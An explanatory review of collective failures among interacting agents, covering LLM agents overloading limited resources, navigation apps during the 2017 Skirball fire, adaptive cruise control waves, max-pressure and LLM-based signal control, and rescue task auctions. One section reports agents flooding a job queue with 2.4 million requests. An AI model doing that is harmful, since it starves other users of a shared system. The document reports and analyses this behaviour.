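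Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win each round. No strategy can work for everyone, because if all the agents follow it, they choose the same side and lose.

The damage from similar choices follows from a short formula. Suppose each of N agents requests a resource with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the number of requests is

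Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 cars each head for a 60-space car park with probability ½, an average of 50 arrive. If their choices are independent, the standard deviation is 5 cars and the car park overflows about 2% of the time. A correlation of just 0.1 between each pair of choices raises the standard deviation to 16.5 cars and the chance of overflow to roughly a quarter. The average is still 50, so a planner who looks only at average demand would miss the added risk.

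### Language models competing for limited places

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested whether LLM agents avoid overloading a limited resource. They ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of the resource. In the main comparison, four agents competed for two units. Demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds with larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and in 53.8% with smaller models from the same companies. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the figure would have been 31.25%.

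The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. Both affect the results a lot. For example, when three agents competed for one unit, overload was 25% if the prompt described them all as cautious and 89% if it described them all as optimists.

The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. With two units available, an overload involves at least three of the four agents, so a 72.5% overload rate means the average agent takes part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent experiments with large models in a category whose members took part in overloads in about 21% of rounds on average. These agents may well have done worse than coin flips, but the exact figure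 of 72.5% deserves little weight.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment with seven agents. They used GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device without an internet connection. Each model read the recent numbers of requests and predicted the next one, and a program turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition between 0 and 1. If the forecast gave an 80% chance of room, an agent with disposition 1 made a request with probability 80%, and an agent with disposition 0 made one with probability 20%.

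Johnson could switch four variables separately:

- nature, meaning whether the agents used different models or copies of one
- nurture, meaning whether their dispositions changed with experience
- culture, meaning whether they formed "tribes" with similar dispositions
- scarcity, meaning how many of the seven agents the resource could serve, from one to six

When the resource could serve only one agent, groups with different models, learning and tribes overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Seven agents that each independently made a request with probability 1/7 would overload it in about 26%. Independent random choices led to the least overload when there were fewer than four places. With four or more places, the groups with different models and learning had the least overload, and almost none when places were plentiful. The best approach changed when there were about half as many places as agents,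 including in groups of 11 and 15.

The seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three and one loner. When one tribe made requests, the other tended to hold back, leaving three or four requests at a time. That was too many for two places but not for four. Tribes helped when places were scarce because they kept all seven agents from making requests at once. In groups of 15, tribes cut overload by 11.9 percentage points with six places but raised it by 8.9 points with ten.

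The crossover concerns how many features the group has, not how capable its models are. A program outside the models formed the tribes, and it is not known whether agents would form them unprompted. When places were plentiful, overload was low partly because the tribal groups left some empty, still averaging only three or four requests when there was room for more.

Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware. But the supporting evidence comes from a group whose members each chose independently at random, with odds matched to the capacity. Identical models that learned from experience did worst when capacity was scarce. The firmware can therefore be identical, but it must make each car choose at random whether to charge, using the correct odds of two in seven.

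A pilot study with newer models suggests that a better model helps its owner only while it is rare. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had groups of 11 agents play the minority game. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point each round and losers lost one. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the others. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points per round less than the Flash-Lite agents.

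The researchers explain this with a simple model. Suppose the weaker agents lean towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the other side with probability q. The stronger agents then win until their share of the group reaches

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Agents that try to avoid a crowd become the crowd themselves once they exceed a certain share of the total. Estimates of ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 put this threshold at 0.14, or about one and a half agents out of 11, and the measured advantage disappeared at about 0.13. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only one to three runs per setting, the data would allow a prediction anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

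Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to break ties with the others. This did not restore the stronger model's advantage, and few agents used the number to randomise their choice. Making the random choice in code after the model has answered is therefore better than asking the model to be unpredictable.

### A job queue flooded with requests

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case closer to ordinary software work, in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

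The agents' incentives resemble those of drivers on Pigou's narrow road. Each extra request slightly improves an agent's own chances but makes things worse for all the others. The flooding was probably worse because the agents were similar and all found the same trick. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs a well-behaved group would have completed, so the run shows how extreme the flooding became but not how much work was lost.

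Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions. The queue could instead limit how many requests each agent makes, which would not require the agents to cooperate. Such a limit would matter in a regional system that assigns hospital beds after an earthquake, because every ambulance's agent would have a good reason to keep sending requests.

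### Evacuations

In December 2017, the Skirball fire, one of several wildfires around Los Angeles, closed part of the 405 freeway. Police said navigation apps had sent some drivers avoiding the closure into burning neighbourhoods, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). Officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had sent there, as Slate reported in *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017). Police later told CBS News that people could still use the apps, but with caution near the fires.

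The city councillor Paul Koretz said in a motion that the apps chose evacuated streets because their data showed no traffic there, according to Orange County Coast's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires*. Empty streets are normally fast, but these were empty because people had fled. A Waze spokeswoman told Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade magazine, that Waze had marked about 150 road segments as closed by 7 December and was struggling to keep up with the fires.

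The main failure was missing information about the closures, and the shared advice then spread the error to many drivers at once. The motion also blamed the apps for congestion on streets that officials were trying to close, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The congestion claim is less certain because these accounts rely on statements from officials and drivers rather than counts of cars.

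Crowding matters more in an evacuation than on a commute, because the aim is to get the last car out as soon as possible. Suppose 1,000 cars must leave a town by two roads that each carry 20 cars a minute. An even split empties the town in 25 minutes. If 60% of drivers use one app that sends them all to the same road and the rest split evenly, that road has to carry 800 cars. The evacuation then takes 40 minutes, and the other road is empty for the last 30.

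Drivers in an evacuation would also have little chance to learn. In the mixed groups with 15 agents, people chose the emptier road 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% in rounds 31 to 40, but an evacuation is more like a single round. The Sioux Falls calculation suggests that selfish choices add little delay in very heavy traffic, but it assumes that drivers have already found an equilibrium, and it leaves out stop-and-go waves and queues that block junctions. When a whole town has to evacuate at once, outdated or identical advice is probably a bigger danger than selfishness.

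Of the four remedies, tolls are out of the question when people are fleeing a fire, and few families would let a coin flip decide their route. Assigning each neighbourhood an exit road in advance splits the traffic without a working phone network, and police at the main junctions can enforce it. Some families will have to take the longer road, perhaps with smoke in view, and they are the most likely to turn around. The plan also has to change as the fire changes. If one of the two roads runs into the flames, everyone should take the other despite the crowding, and an app that kept dividing drivers evenly between the two would send half of them towards the fire.

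## How vehicles and traffic signals disturb one another

Route choice determines how many cars use a road. How smoothly they move depends on how each car reacts to the one in front and, in a city, on how each traffic signal reacts to the cars arriving from neighbouring signals.

### How light braking becomes a jam

Suppose a driver in dense traffic slows briefly from 50 to 47 mph. The driver behind reacts a moment late, so the gap between them shrinks, and the second driver has to slow to a little below 47 to restore it. The next driver faces a slightly bigger dip and overshoots again. If every car makes the dip 10% larger, after 20 cars it has grown from 3 mph to about 20 mph (a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7). Ten cars later it would exceed 50 mph, so traffic would stop. By then the driver who braked first has driven on. The jam moves backwards along the road as cars leave its front and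 join its rear.

Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if such disturbances do not grow from car to car. Any change in speed is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, and a car may react differently to each. The gain G(ω) is the size of the follower's oscillation divided by the size of the leader's at frequency ω. String stability requires

G(ω) ≤ 1 at every frequency ω

With a gain of 0.9, the 3 mph dip would shrink to less than 0.4 mph after 20 cars. But if the gain is above 1 for even a narrow range of frequencies, disturbances in that range will grow.

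Adaptive cruise control, which slows a car automatically to keep a gap to the one ahead, shows what the condition demands. A common model of it is

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the car covers in T seconds. If the car reacts without delay, it is string stable exactly when

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A longer time gap or a stronger reaction to speed differences makes the condition easier to meet. A car that keeps the same distance at every speed has T = 0, so it can never meet the condition.

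### Cruise control that amplifies waves

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They had each car follow a lead car through planned speed changes, covering more than 1,200 miles in total, and fitted the model above, with an added sensor delay, to each car's behaviour. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition is between 0.3 and 0.9, far short of 2, and the delay makes stability even harder to achieve.

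The researchers then put seven cars of the same model in a line behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, and its driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 to about 25 mph over the seven cars, or about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a smaller drop, so simulation alone would have understated the problem.

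Whether a disturbance grows also depends on its type. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 luxury electric car was also string unstable but could still damp some disturbances in a line of moderate length. Similarly, with the fitted values for the model in the seven-car test, speed oscillations that take longer than about 19 seconds per cycle grow, and quicker ones shrink. An unstable car could therefore pass a test that uses only quick taps on the brakes.

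These results don't show that cruise control is worse than human driving, because neither experiment compared the two. Newer cars may also behave differently.

### Cars that damp waves

Human drivers produce the same waves without software. Sugiyama and colleagues showed this in Japan with about 20 cars on a circular track that had no junctions, lane changes or other obstacles. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring, one of which could control its own speed. A wave formed each time people drove all the cars, and it died down once the one car began to smooth its speed. Fuel use fell by up to 40% and the flow of cars rose by up to 15%, compared with when the wave was present. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave came back when the car returned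 to human control, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

The car drove at roughly the average speed of the traffic and let the gap ahead grow and shrink, slowing further only when the gap became too short. It covered the same distance in the same time as its neighbours but did not pass their stops on to the cars behind. In one of the three experiments, a trained human driver followed this simple rule with a similar effect, so the benefit came from the style of driving rather than from automation.

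Ring-road experiments exaggerate stop-and-go waves. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) notes that they produced about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real motorway, at speeds below 30 mph. The drivers on Stern's ring were also told to close any gap that opened, and no other car could cut in.

In November 2022 a research consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, with 100 cars of three makes in ordinary traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchical design in which a central planner sent target speeds over the mobile network and a controller in each car combined the target with the car's own sensor readings. The test cars reported their speeds every second, but the planner also relied on commercial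 traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over half-mile stretches. A wave moving backwards at 12 mph travels 0.6 miles in three minutes, so the planner had to estimate its current position.

On the Nissans and Cadillacs, the controllers changed the settings of the factory cruise control. So the same kind of equipment that amplified waves in the seven-car test can help damp them if given different targets.

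Cameras along about four miles of the road tracked every vehicle. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes made the speeds of the surrounding traffic more even. Ji and colleagues list a 12–16% reduction in carbon dioxide, based on field data, for controllers that used reinforcement learning. Such figures are hard to generalise because a field test covers few vehicles and traffic varies from day to day.

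Ji and colleagues therefore asked how much smoothing could save at best. They reconstructed car trips from nine weeks of rush-hour data on the same road and calculated a smoother version of each, with the same start, end and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of its original position or fall more than 0.1 miles behind it. Estimated carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars fell by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and the potential reduction for trucks was about twice as large.

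This is an upper bound for that gap limit, and actual results may be lower. A gap of 0.1 miles is 160 metres, and in earlier field experiments other drivers moved into such gaps or tailgated the car that left them. Smoother driving also does not always save much fuel. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (Wang, 2025) reports simulations in which a controller cut speed oscillations in a ten-vehicle line by up to 47% but fuel use by at most 2.7%.

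### Max-pressure control

City signals are designed to stop traffic, so no style of driving can remove stop-and-go there. The danger is that a signal clears its own queue by sending cars into a street that has no room for them. Max-pressure control takes the next street into account. Each movement through a junction, such as northbound traffic going straight on, has a pressure equal to the queue waiting to make it minus the queue on the road ahead. For each group of movements that can have a green light together, the controller adds up the pressures, then gives the green light to the group with the highest total.

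| Green for | Movement | Cars waiting | Cars queuing ahead | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west road | Eastbound | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| | Westbound | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| North–south road | Northbound | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| | Southbound | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A controller that served the longest queues would choose the east–west road, where 18 cars are waiting. Max-pressure compares each road's pressure, which is the queues on its approaches minus the queues on its exits. It chooses the north–south road, with a pressure of 8 against 3, because the queues ahead of its cars are shorter. Suppose five northbound and three southbound cars cross and join those queues. The north–south pressure is now (3 − 6) + (0 − 5) = −8, so the east–west road gets the next green. Each junction needs only the queue lengths on its own approaches and exits, with no central computer or demand forecast.

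*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the rule's mathematical guarantee for a single junction. If some signal plan could serve the average arrivals with capacity to spare, max-pressure keeps the expected total queue below a fixed limit. For example, suppose a green light clears ten cars a minute and only one of two roads can have green at a time. If four cars a minute arrive on one road and five on the other, the roads need green for 40% and 50% of the time, which leaves 10% spare. If six and five arrive, they need 110%, and no rule can prevent the queues from growing.

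The usual proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths, in which one long queue counts for more than several short ones. Max-pressure picks the phase expected to reduce this sum the most. If some plan has spare capacity, it would reduce the sum on average whenever queues are long, and max-pressure does at least as well.

The proof's weak point is that it sets no upper limit on the length of a queue. In each period, the new queue is the old one plus arrivals minus departures, with a minimum of zero. The proof could therefore hold with an average queue of 200 cars on a street that has room for 20. On a real street, the 21st car blocks the junction behind it, and a green light there no longer clears ten cars a minute.

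### How a ring of junctions locks

Engineers call this blocking spillback, and it can stop a whole neighbourhood. For example, four junctions at the corners of a city block might be joined by single-lane, one-way streets that each hold 20 cars. All four streets are full, and the first car on each is heading for the next side of the block. The first car on street 1 cannot move until there is a space on street 2. Street 2 is blocked in the same way by street 3, street 3 by street 4, and street 4 by street 1, so none of the four leading cars could move even if they all had a green light.

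If even one of the four front cars turns off the block, it leaves a space, and the ring can move again. If each front car independently has a 30% chance of needing to continue round the block, all four will need to continue less than 1% of the time. But if cars from outside fill every space, new cars keep reaching the front, and eventually all four front cars will need to continue at once. A navigation app that sends many cars down one of the streets can keep the ring full, and a car that stops at a dark signal can block it directly.

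Plain max-pressure control may make this worse. If 25 cars are waiting to enter one of the full streets, the pressure is 25 − 20 = 5, so that movement can get a green light although no car can enter. Payra and colleagues divide each queue by the capacity of its road, so a movement into a full road can never have positive pressure. If the entry road holds 50 cars, the pressure becomes 25/50 − 20/20 = −0.5. But no signal setting can free the ring once it has locked, so the controllers have to hold traffic outside before the streets fill up.

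### Signals that learn at the same time

Engineers can also have each signal learn its own rule through reinforcement learning, for instance with a higher reward when fewer cars are waiting.

Like other agents that learn at the same time, traffic signals change the problem for their neighbours as they learn. Suppose junction A gives long greens and releases cars in groups of 30. Junction B, one street further on, learns to stay green until a large group has passed. Then A learns that shorter greens reduce its own queues and starts releasing groups of ten. B now stays green for cars that are not coming, and its stored experience reflects A's old timing. When B adapts, the queues between the two junctions change, and so does the best choice for A.

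In mathematical terms, the chance that B's situation s turns into s′ after its action b is

P(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where π(a | s) is the probability that A takes action a. Each time A learns, π changes, and so does the left side. The guarantee for a single learner assumes that this probability stays fixed.

Sharing information reduces the problem. Han and colleagues describe an early method that included data from neighbouring junctions when estimating how long cars would wait. CoLight goes further by letting each junction learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Designers can also reward all junctions for reducing total delay, so that one junction gains nothing by moving its queue to another. Another option is to stop all learning before the signals go into use. The junctions' policies then no longer change in ways that disrupt their neighbours, but they also can't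 adapt when a bridge closes.

### From simulator to street

A simulator usually gives the controller correct queue lengths, but a real detector can break. Suppose the northbound detector in the table above fails and always reports zero. The controller then calculates the north–south pressure as (0 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 0, so the east–west road gets the green light with a pressure of 3, and the northbound queue keeps growing undetected. If the junction to the south uses the same detector to measure the road ahead, its controller treats that road as empty and sends more cars into it. A limit on how long any road can wait for green would contain the damage at the first junction, and a check for detectors that report zero throughout rush hour could protect both.

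Han and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning agents often depend on the environment in which they trained and cope poorly with unexpected events. Controllers trained in a simulator can still work on real roads. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes how controllers went from simulation to the 100-car trial, and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) covers a group of learned controllers that set speed limits on Interstate 24. Both systems are for motorways, where a poor speed target mostly wastes time and fuel, whereas a poor signal decision in a city can block the next junction.

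Lee and colleagues, who ran the 100-car trial, write that they might not fully understand the road, or their ability to control it, until testing began. They therefore built the system from interchangeable parts so that they could choose each day's controller using data less than 24 hours old. A city with hundreds of signals would have to set up its own test days to do the same.

### Two emergency vehicles at one junction

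Many traffic signals can turn green for an approaching ambulance, but they cannot do so for two vehicles on crossing roads at the same time. Suppose an ambulance and a fire engine are both ten seconds from a junction. Each needs five seconds to cross, and changing the lights safely takes another five. If the ambulance goes first, the fire engine waits ten seconds. But if the controller always acts on the latest request, and each vehicle repeats its request every three seconds, the lights may never finish changing and both vehicles could be stuck.

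A fixed order of priority prevents this, as long as the controller finishes each change before evaluating another. Neighbouring junctions also need the same order, because if one ranks vehicles by type and the next by arrival time, the ambulance may wait at one and the fire engine at the other.

Priority also uses up capacity. In the earlier example, where ordinary traffic needed 90% of the time, emergency requests that took 12 seconds of every minute would leave it only 80%. Queues would then grow for as long as the requests continued, and emergency vehicles would eventually get stuck in them too. This is unlikely on a normal day but plausible near a hospital after an earthquake.

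### Language models at the signal

In the SIGMA system by Payra and colleagues, an operator types an instruction about an emergency vehicle, and a language model turns it into 16 zeros and ones, one for each route through the junction. A separate reinforcement-learning controller then chooses the green phase, weighing these priorities against queues, waiting times and the smoothness of signal changes. In LLMLight and its version for cooperating junctions, CoLLMLight, the language model picks the phase itself.

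Payra and colleagues compared it with three other controllers in simulation. Actuated control extends or ends a green phase in response to passing cars, and the deep Q-network is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Controller | Emergency vehicles' average wait (s) | All vehicles' average wait (s) | Average longest wait per approach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 91 | 108 | 231 |
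| Actuated | 87 | 100 | 187 |
| Deep Q-network | 30 | 86 | 122 |
| SIGMA | 23 | 78 | 133 |

The large improvement over the first two controllers is weak evidence for the value of language models, because neither controller could give emergency vehicles priority. The deep Q-network received the same 16 numbers as SIGMA and came within about six seconds of it. Payra and colleagues acknowledge that any other program producing those numbers could replace the language model, and a transmitter in the ambulance might do so with less risk of misunderstanding. The benefit of priority itself is clearer. When the researchers removed the emergency goal, emergency vehicles waited 72 seconds on average, while the average wait for all vehicles fell by only about two seconds.

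These emergency results come from synthetic traffic at a single junction. The researchers switched emergency priority off in a second test, which used simulated copies of four junctions in Kolkata. Neither test shows what happens when priority at one junction sends a queue into the next. The 16 numbers also cannot represent which of two emergency vehicles is more urgent, so when their requests conflict, the choice may depend on ordinary queues.

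If the language model times out or loses its connection, SIGMA sets all 16 numbers to zero and continues with queue and waiting-time data. Ordinary traffic keeps moving, but the controller treats an ambulance like any other vehicle. The 72-second figure comes from a version without the emergency goal, so it does not measure the effect of such an outage.

Setting the numbers to zero could remove priority from an ambulance that is still on its way. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) compares a failed call to a lost message in a control network, after which the controller keeps using the last value it received. At a junction, this would preserve the ambulance's priority, but could also hold the light for one that has already passed. An expiry time on each request would avoid both problems during short outages.

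A wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer, since it doesn't trigger the fallback. If the model confuses north with south, the controller receives a valid list of numbers and prioritises the wrong road. Du and Chan recommend using language models only as slow supervisors of a fast controller that engineers can verify is safe. However, they report that formal proofs of stability for such combinations are mostly missing.

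Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, reviewed 42 groups of studies published up to 3 August 2026. Four groups covered signal control and public transport operations; they included LLMLight but not CoLLMLight or SIGMA. The reviewers found no demonstrated superiority over specialist controllers and no controlled test on real streets. None of the four comparisons isolated what the language model contributed. This does not show that language models control signals badly. The reviewers name optimisation, max-pressure control and multi-agent reinforcement learning as the right standards of comparison. SIGMA's published tests do not include a pure max-pressure controller or a network of signals that learn.

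## How rescue agents divide the work and where that breaks down

Vehicles and traffic signals mostly need to avoid disturbing one another. Rescue agents also have to decide who does which job, often while the radio network is failing. Researchers call this problem task allocation.

Suppose n agents face m tasks, and each agent i follows an ordered list of tasks. The travel times along that list determine the time tᵢⱼ at which agent i reaches task j. Each task has a value vⱼ, a deadline dⱼ and a number kⱼ of agents that it needs. The problem is to choose the lists that

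maximise Σⱼ vⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is 1 if at least kⱼ agents reach task j by time dⱼ, and 0 otherwise. A beam that takes two robots to lift has kⱼ = 2, so a single robot that reaches it achieves nothing.

If there are no deadlines, the planner can minimise either the total distance travelled or the longest single route. These goals conflict because sending one robot to several targets close together reduces total travel but makes the last survivor on its list wait longer.

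The number of possible plans also grows quickly as agents and targets are added. Counting the order of visits, three drones can divide four survivors among themselves in 360 ways, while four robots can divide ten targets in more than a billion.

### An auction with three drones and four survivors

Many rescue simulations use auctions, in which agents bid for tasks. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which needs no auctioneer. Each agent alternates between two phases. First it builds a list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that most increases its own score, skipping any task for which it has a higher bid on record. Then it exchanges records of the highest bids with its neighbours and drops any task on which another agent has outbid it.

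Suppose four people are stranded along a straight river valley. Measured in minutes of flight from the western end, drones A, B and C start at 0, 9 and 20, and survivors 1 to 4 are at 4, 7, 12 and 18. Drones A and C carry one medical kit each, and B carries two. A drone that reaches a survivor after t minutes scores 30 − t points, which gives these opening bids:

| | Survivor 1 | Survivor 2 | Survivor 3 | Survivor 4 |
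|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 26 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Drone B | 25 | 28 | 27 | 21 |
| Drone C | 14 | 17 | 22 | 28 |

A picks survivor 1 and C picks survivor 4. B picks survivor 2, then calculates the points for a second stop. It could go on to reach survivor 1 at minute 5, for 25 points, or survivor 3 at minute 7, for 23 points, so it adds survivor 1.

When the drones exchange bids, A's 26 beats B's 25, so B drops survivor 1. In the next round, B adds survivor 3 for 23 points. No other drone outbids it, and the auction ends. All four survivors get a kit within seven minutes, and the total of 105 points is the highest possible.

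If B had instead lost survivor 2, it would also have had to withdraw its bid for survivor 3, because it had calculated the 23 points for a flight from survivor 2.

Choi and colleagues proved that the auction ends without conflicts and achieves at least half the best possible score, provided that adding tasks to an agent's bundle never makes another task more valuable to that agent. The score guarantee also assumes that the agents have the same information. The basic method gives each task to one agent, so it needs an extension for the beam that takes two robots to lift.

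### The same rescue with a lost message

Now suppose a ridge blocks A's radio, and survivor 3 must get a kit within ten minutes. B and C run the auction without A, so B wins survivor 1 with its bid of 25. B flies to survivor 2 and then to survivor 1. A also flies to survivor 1 and arrives at minute 4, one minute before B. No drone is heading for survivor 3, and C has no spare kit.

If B detects that survivor 1 already has a kit, it can turn round and reach survivor 3 at minute 13, six minutes later than planned and three minutes too late. If B drops its kit without checking, survivor 3 gets nothing. The problem does not show up as a conflict in any drone's own records.

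If the ridge had blocked only the link between A and B, C could have passed A's bid to B. *CC-OPI* (2026), which proposes a method for drones with limited radio range, explains that CBBA can cope with a changing network as long as the links that exist over a limited period, taken together, connect all the agents. Groups that stay isolated may take the same task or miss urgent ones.

Repeating each message helps against random loss. If a quarter of messages fail independently, all three copies of a message fail only 1.6% of the time. But repetition doesn't help when a ridge blocks a drone's signal, because every copy is lost. In some task auctions, a robot acts as auctioneer and monitors whether tasks get done, which offers some protection when a robot fails, according to the survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022). This protection works only while the auctioneer can still communicate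 with the other robots.

### How much message loss matters

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured how often five methods produced a stable plan. A plan counted as stable if it assigned all ten targets to four robots without conflict and then stayed unchanged through repeated checks. Each method had 100 attempts per condition.

| Method | How the robots agree | Stable plans, no loss | Stable plans, half of messages lost |
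|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous CBBA | Bid for bundles | 98 | 9 |
| Performance impact | Compare how much each target lengthens a route | 70 | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm | Exchange and improve complete team plans | 100 | 4 |
| Hybrid consensus | Predict teammates' plans, then exchange claims | 100 | 100 |
| Clone matching | Each calculate the whole team's assignment | 100 | 100 |

The last two results look better than they would in most disasters. Every robot knew all the targets and starting positions from the beginning, so robots using clone matching could calculate the same plan without exchanging allocation messages. Robots that discover survivors as they search would calculate from different information.

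Message loss did less damage in a second test, where the robots moved and replanned as they went. With 40% of messages lost, the longest route under the genetic algorithm rose from 21.9 to 24.4 steps, or about 11%. But these targets had no deadlines, so a robot that arrived late or visited a target twice only wasted time. The simulator also never dropped the messages that prevented collisions.

Planning far ahead becomes riskier on an unreliable network. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), robots used the asynchronous consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), in which each robot claims a bundle of targets in advance. When every message arrived, total travel was shortest with a limit of 12 targets per bundle. When a quarter of messages were lost, the best limit tested was two, and keeping the limit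 at 12 made total travel 14.4% longer and the longest route 30% longer. The researchers suggest that longer bundles leave more outdated commitments in place when messages are lost.

A limit of one target per bundle kept the longest route shortest, whether or not messages got lost. A rescue team that cares most about reaching the last survivor quickly should therefore be wary of long bundles, even when communication is perfect. Both studies used small teams on an open grid, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

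### RoboCup Rescue

Researchers in Japan started RoboCup Rescue after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, and its simulation league has held competitions since 2001. Teams write software for ambulances, fire brigades and police in a simulated city after an earthquake. The jobs depend on one another. For example, an ambulance may be unable to reach a buried person until police clear the road.

The league's classic scoring formula is

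V = (P + S/S₀) × √(B/B₀)

P is the number of people alive at the end, S is their total remaining health, and B is the building area that has not burned. S₀ and B₀ are the values of S and B at the start. S/S₀ is at most 1, so everyone's health together adds no more to the score than one survivor does. Buildings affect the score much more. Saving 100 people at half health and 64% of the building area gives 80.4 points, almost the same as saving 80 people at half health and every building. A team that maximises this score could therefore make choices that a real fire chief would reject.

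Agents see only their surroundings, their voices carry only a short distance, and radio channels have limited capacity. In some scenarios, messages get lost or there is no radio. Many teams responded by dividing the map into sectors at the start and assigning one to each agent. This prevents most duplicated work with very few messages, but an agent in a quiet sector may stay there while victims wait in the next one.

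The competitions show that teams can work within such limits, but we can't tell from the results how much the limits reduce performance, because rival teams also differ in how they plan routes and predict fires. Other researchers later built RMASBench on the same simulator to compare coordination methods under equal conditions.

### Language models fighting a simulated wildfire

*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) tested LLM agents in a larger simulated world, with teams of 3 to 15 firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. It compared four ways of organising a team, all using GPT-4o. In CAMON, a leader assigns tasks, and that role passes from agent to agent. In HMAS-2, a central planner revises its proposals after feedback from the agents. COELA and Embodied have no leader. COELA agents decide at each step whether to act or send a message, while Embodied agents exchange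 messages in rounds before acting.

The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum, first for the small version of each task and then for the large one.

| Task | Agents | CAMON | HMAS-2 | COELA | Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut scattered trees | 3 → 10 | 100 → 96 | 97 → 75 | 78 → 77 | 81 → 67 |
| Cut lines of trees | 3 → 7 | 100 → 90 | 93 → 86 | 100 → 80 | 100 → 86 |
| Find a fire | 3 → 5 | 80 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
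| Transport firefighters | 7 → 14 | 100 → 83 | 73 → 69 | 50 → 69 | 77 → 78 |
| Rescue civilians at a known place | 3 → 3 | 100 → 44 | 78 → 44 | 22 → 0 | 89 → 48 |

Hyun and colleagues report that leaderless teams did worse on large tree-cutting tasks because several agents cut the same tree. The scores for scattered trees only partly support this. COELA's score barely changed, and the score for HMAS-2, which has a central planner, dropped the most.

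The scores also don't isolate the effect of team size, because the maps or workloads grew too. In the rescue task, the same number of firefighters had nine civilians to save instead of three. The percentage of civilians CAMON saved fell by more than half, although the average number saved rose from three to four. With only 3 to 10 runs per setting, some averages are very uncertain.

Every team did badly on the harder tasks. No team saved any civilians when it had to find them first. When the location of a fire was known, all four teams scored worse at extinguishing or containing it than a team that did nothing. The score falls by one point for each tree destroyed and by 20 for each agent lost. With eight firefighters trying to extinguish a fire, the teams finished 74 to 117 points below the idle team, equivalent to losing about four to six firefighters without saving any trees. Agents often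 kept to an old plan after the fire had crossed the line they were defending. When teams had to find the fire first, they scored exactly the same as the idle team.

Better-informed leaders also had more text to process. HMAS-2 sends its planner every agent's observations, and the amount of text grew with the square of the number of agents.

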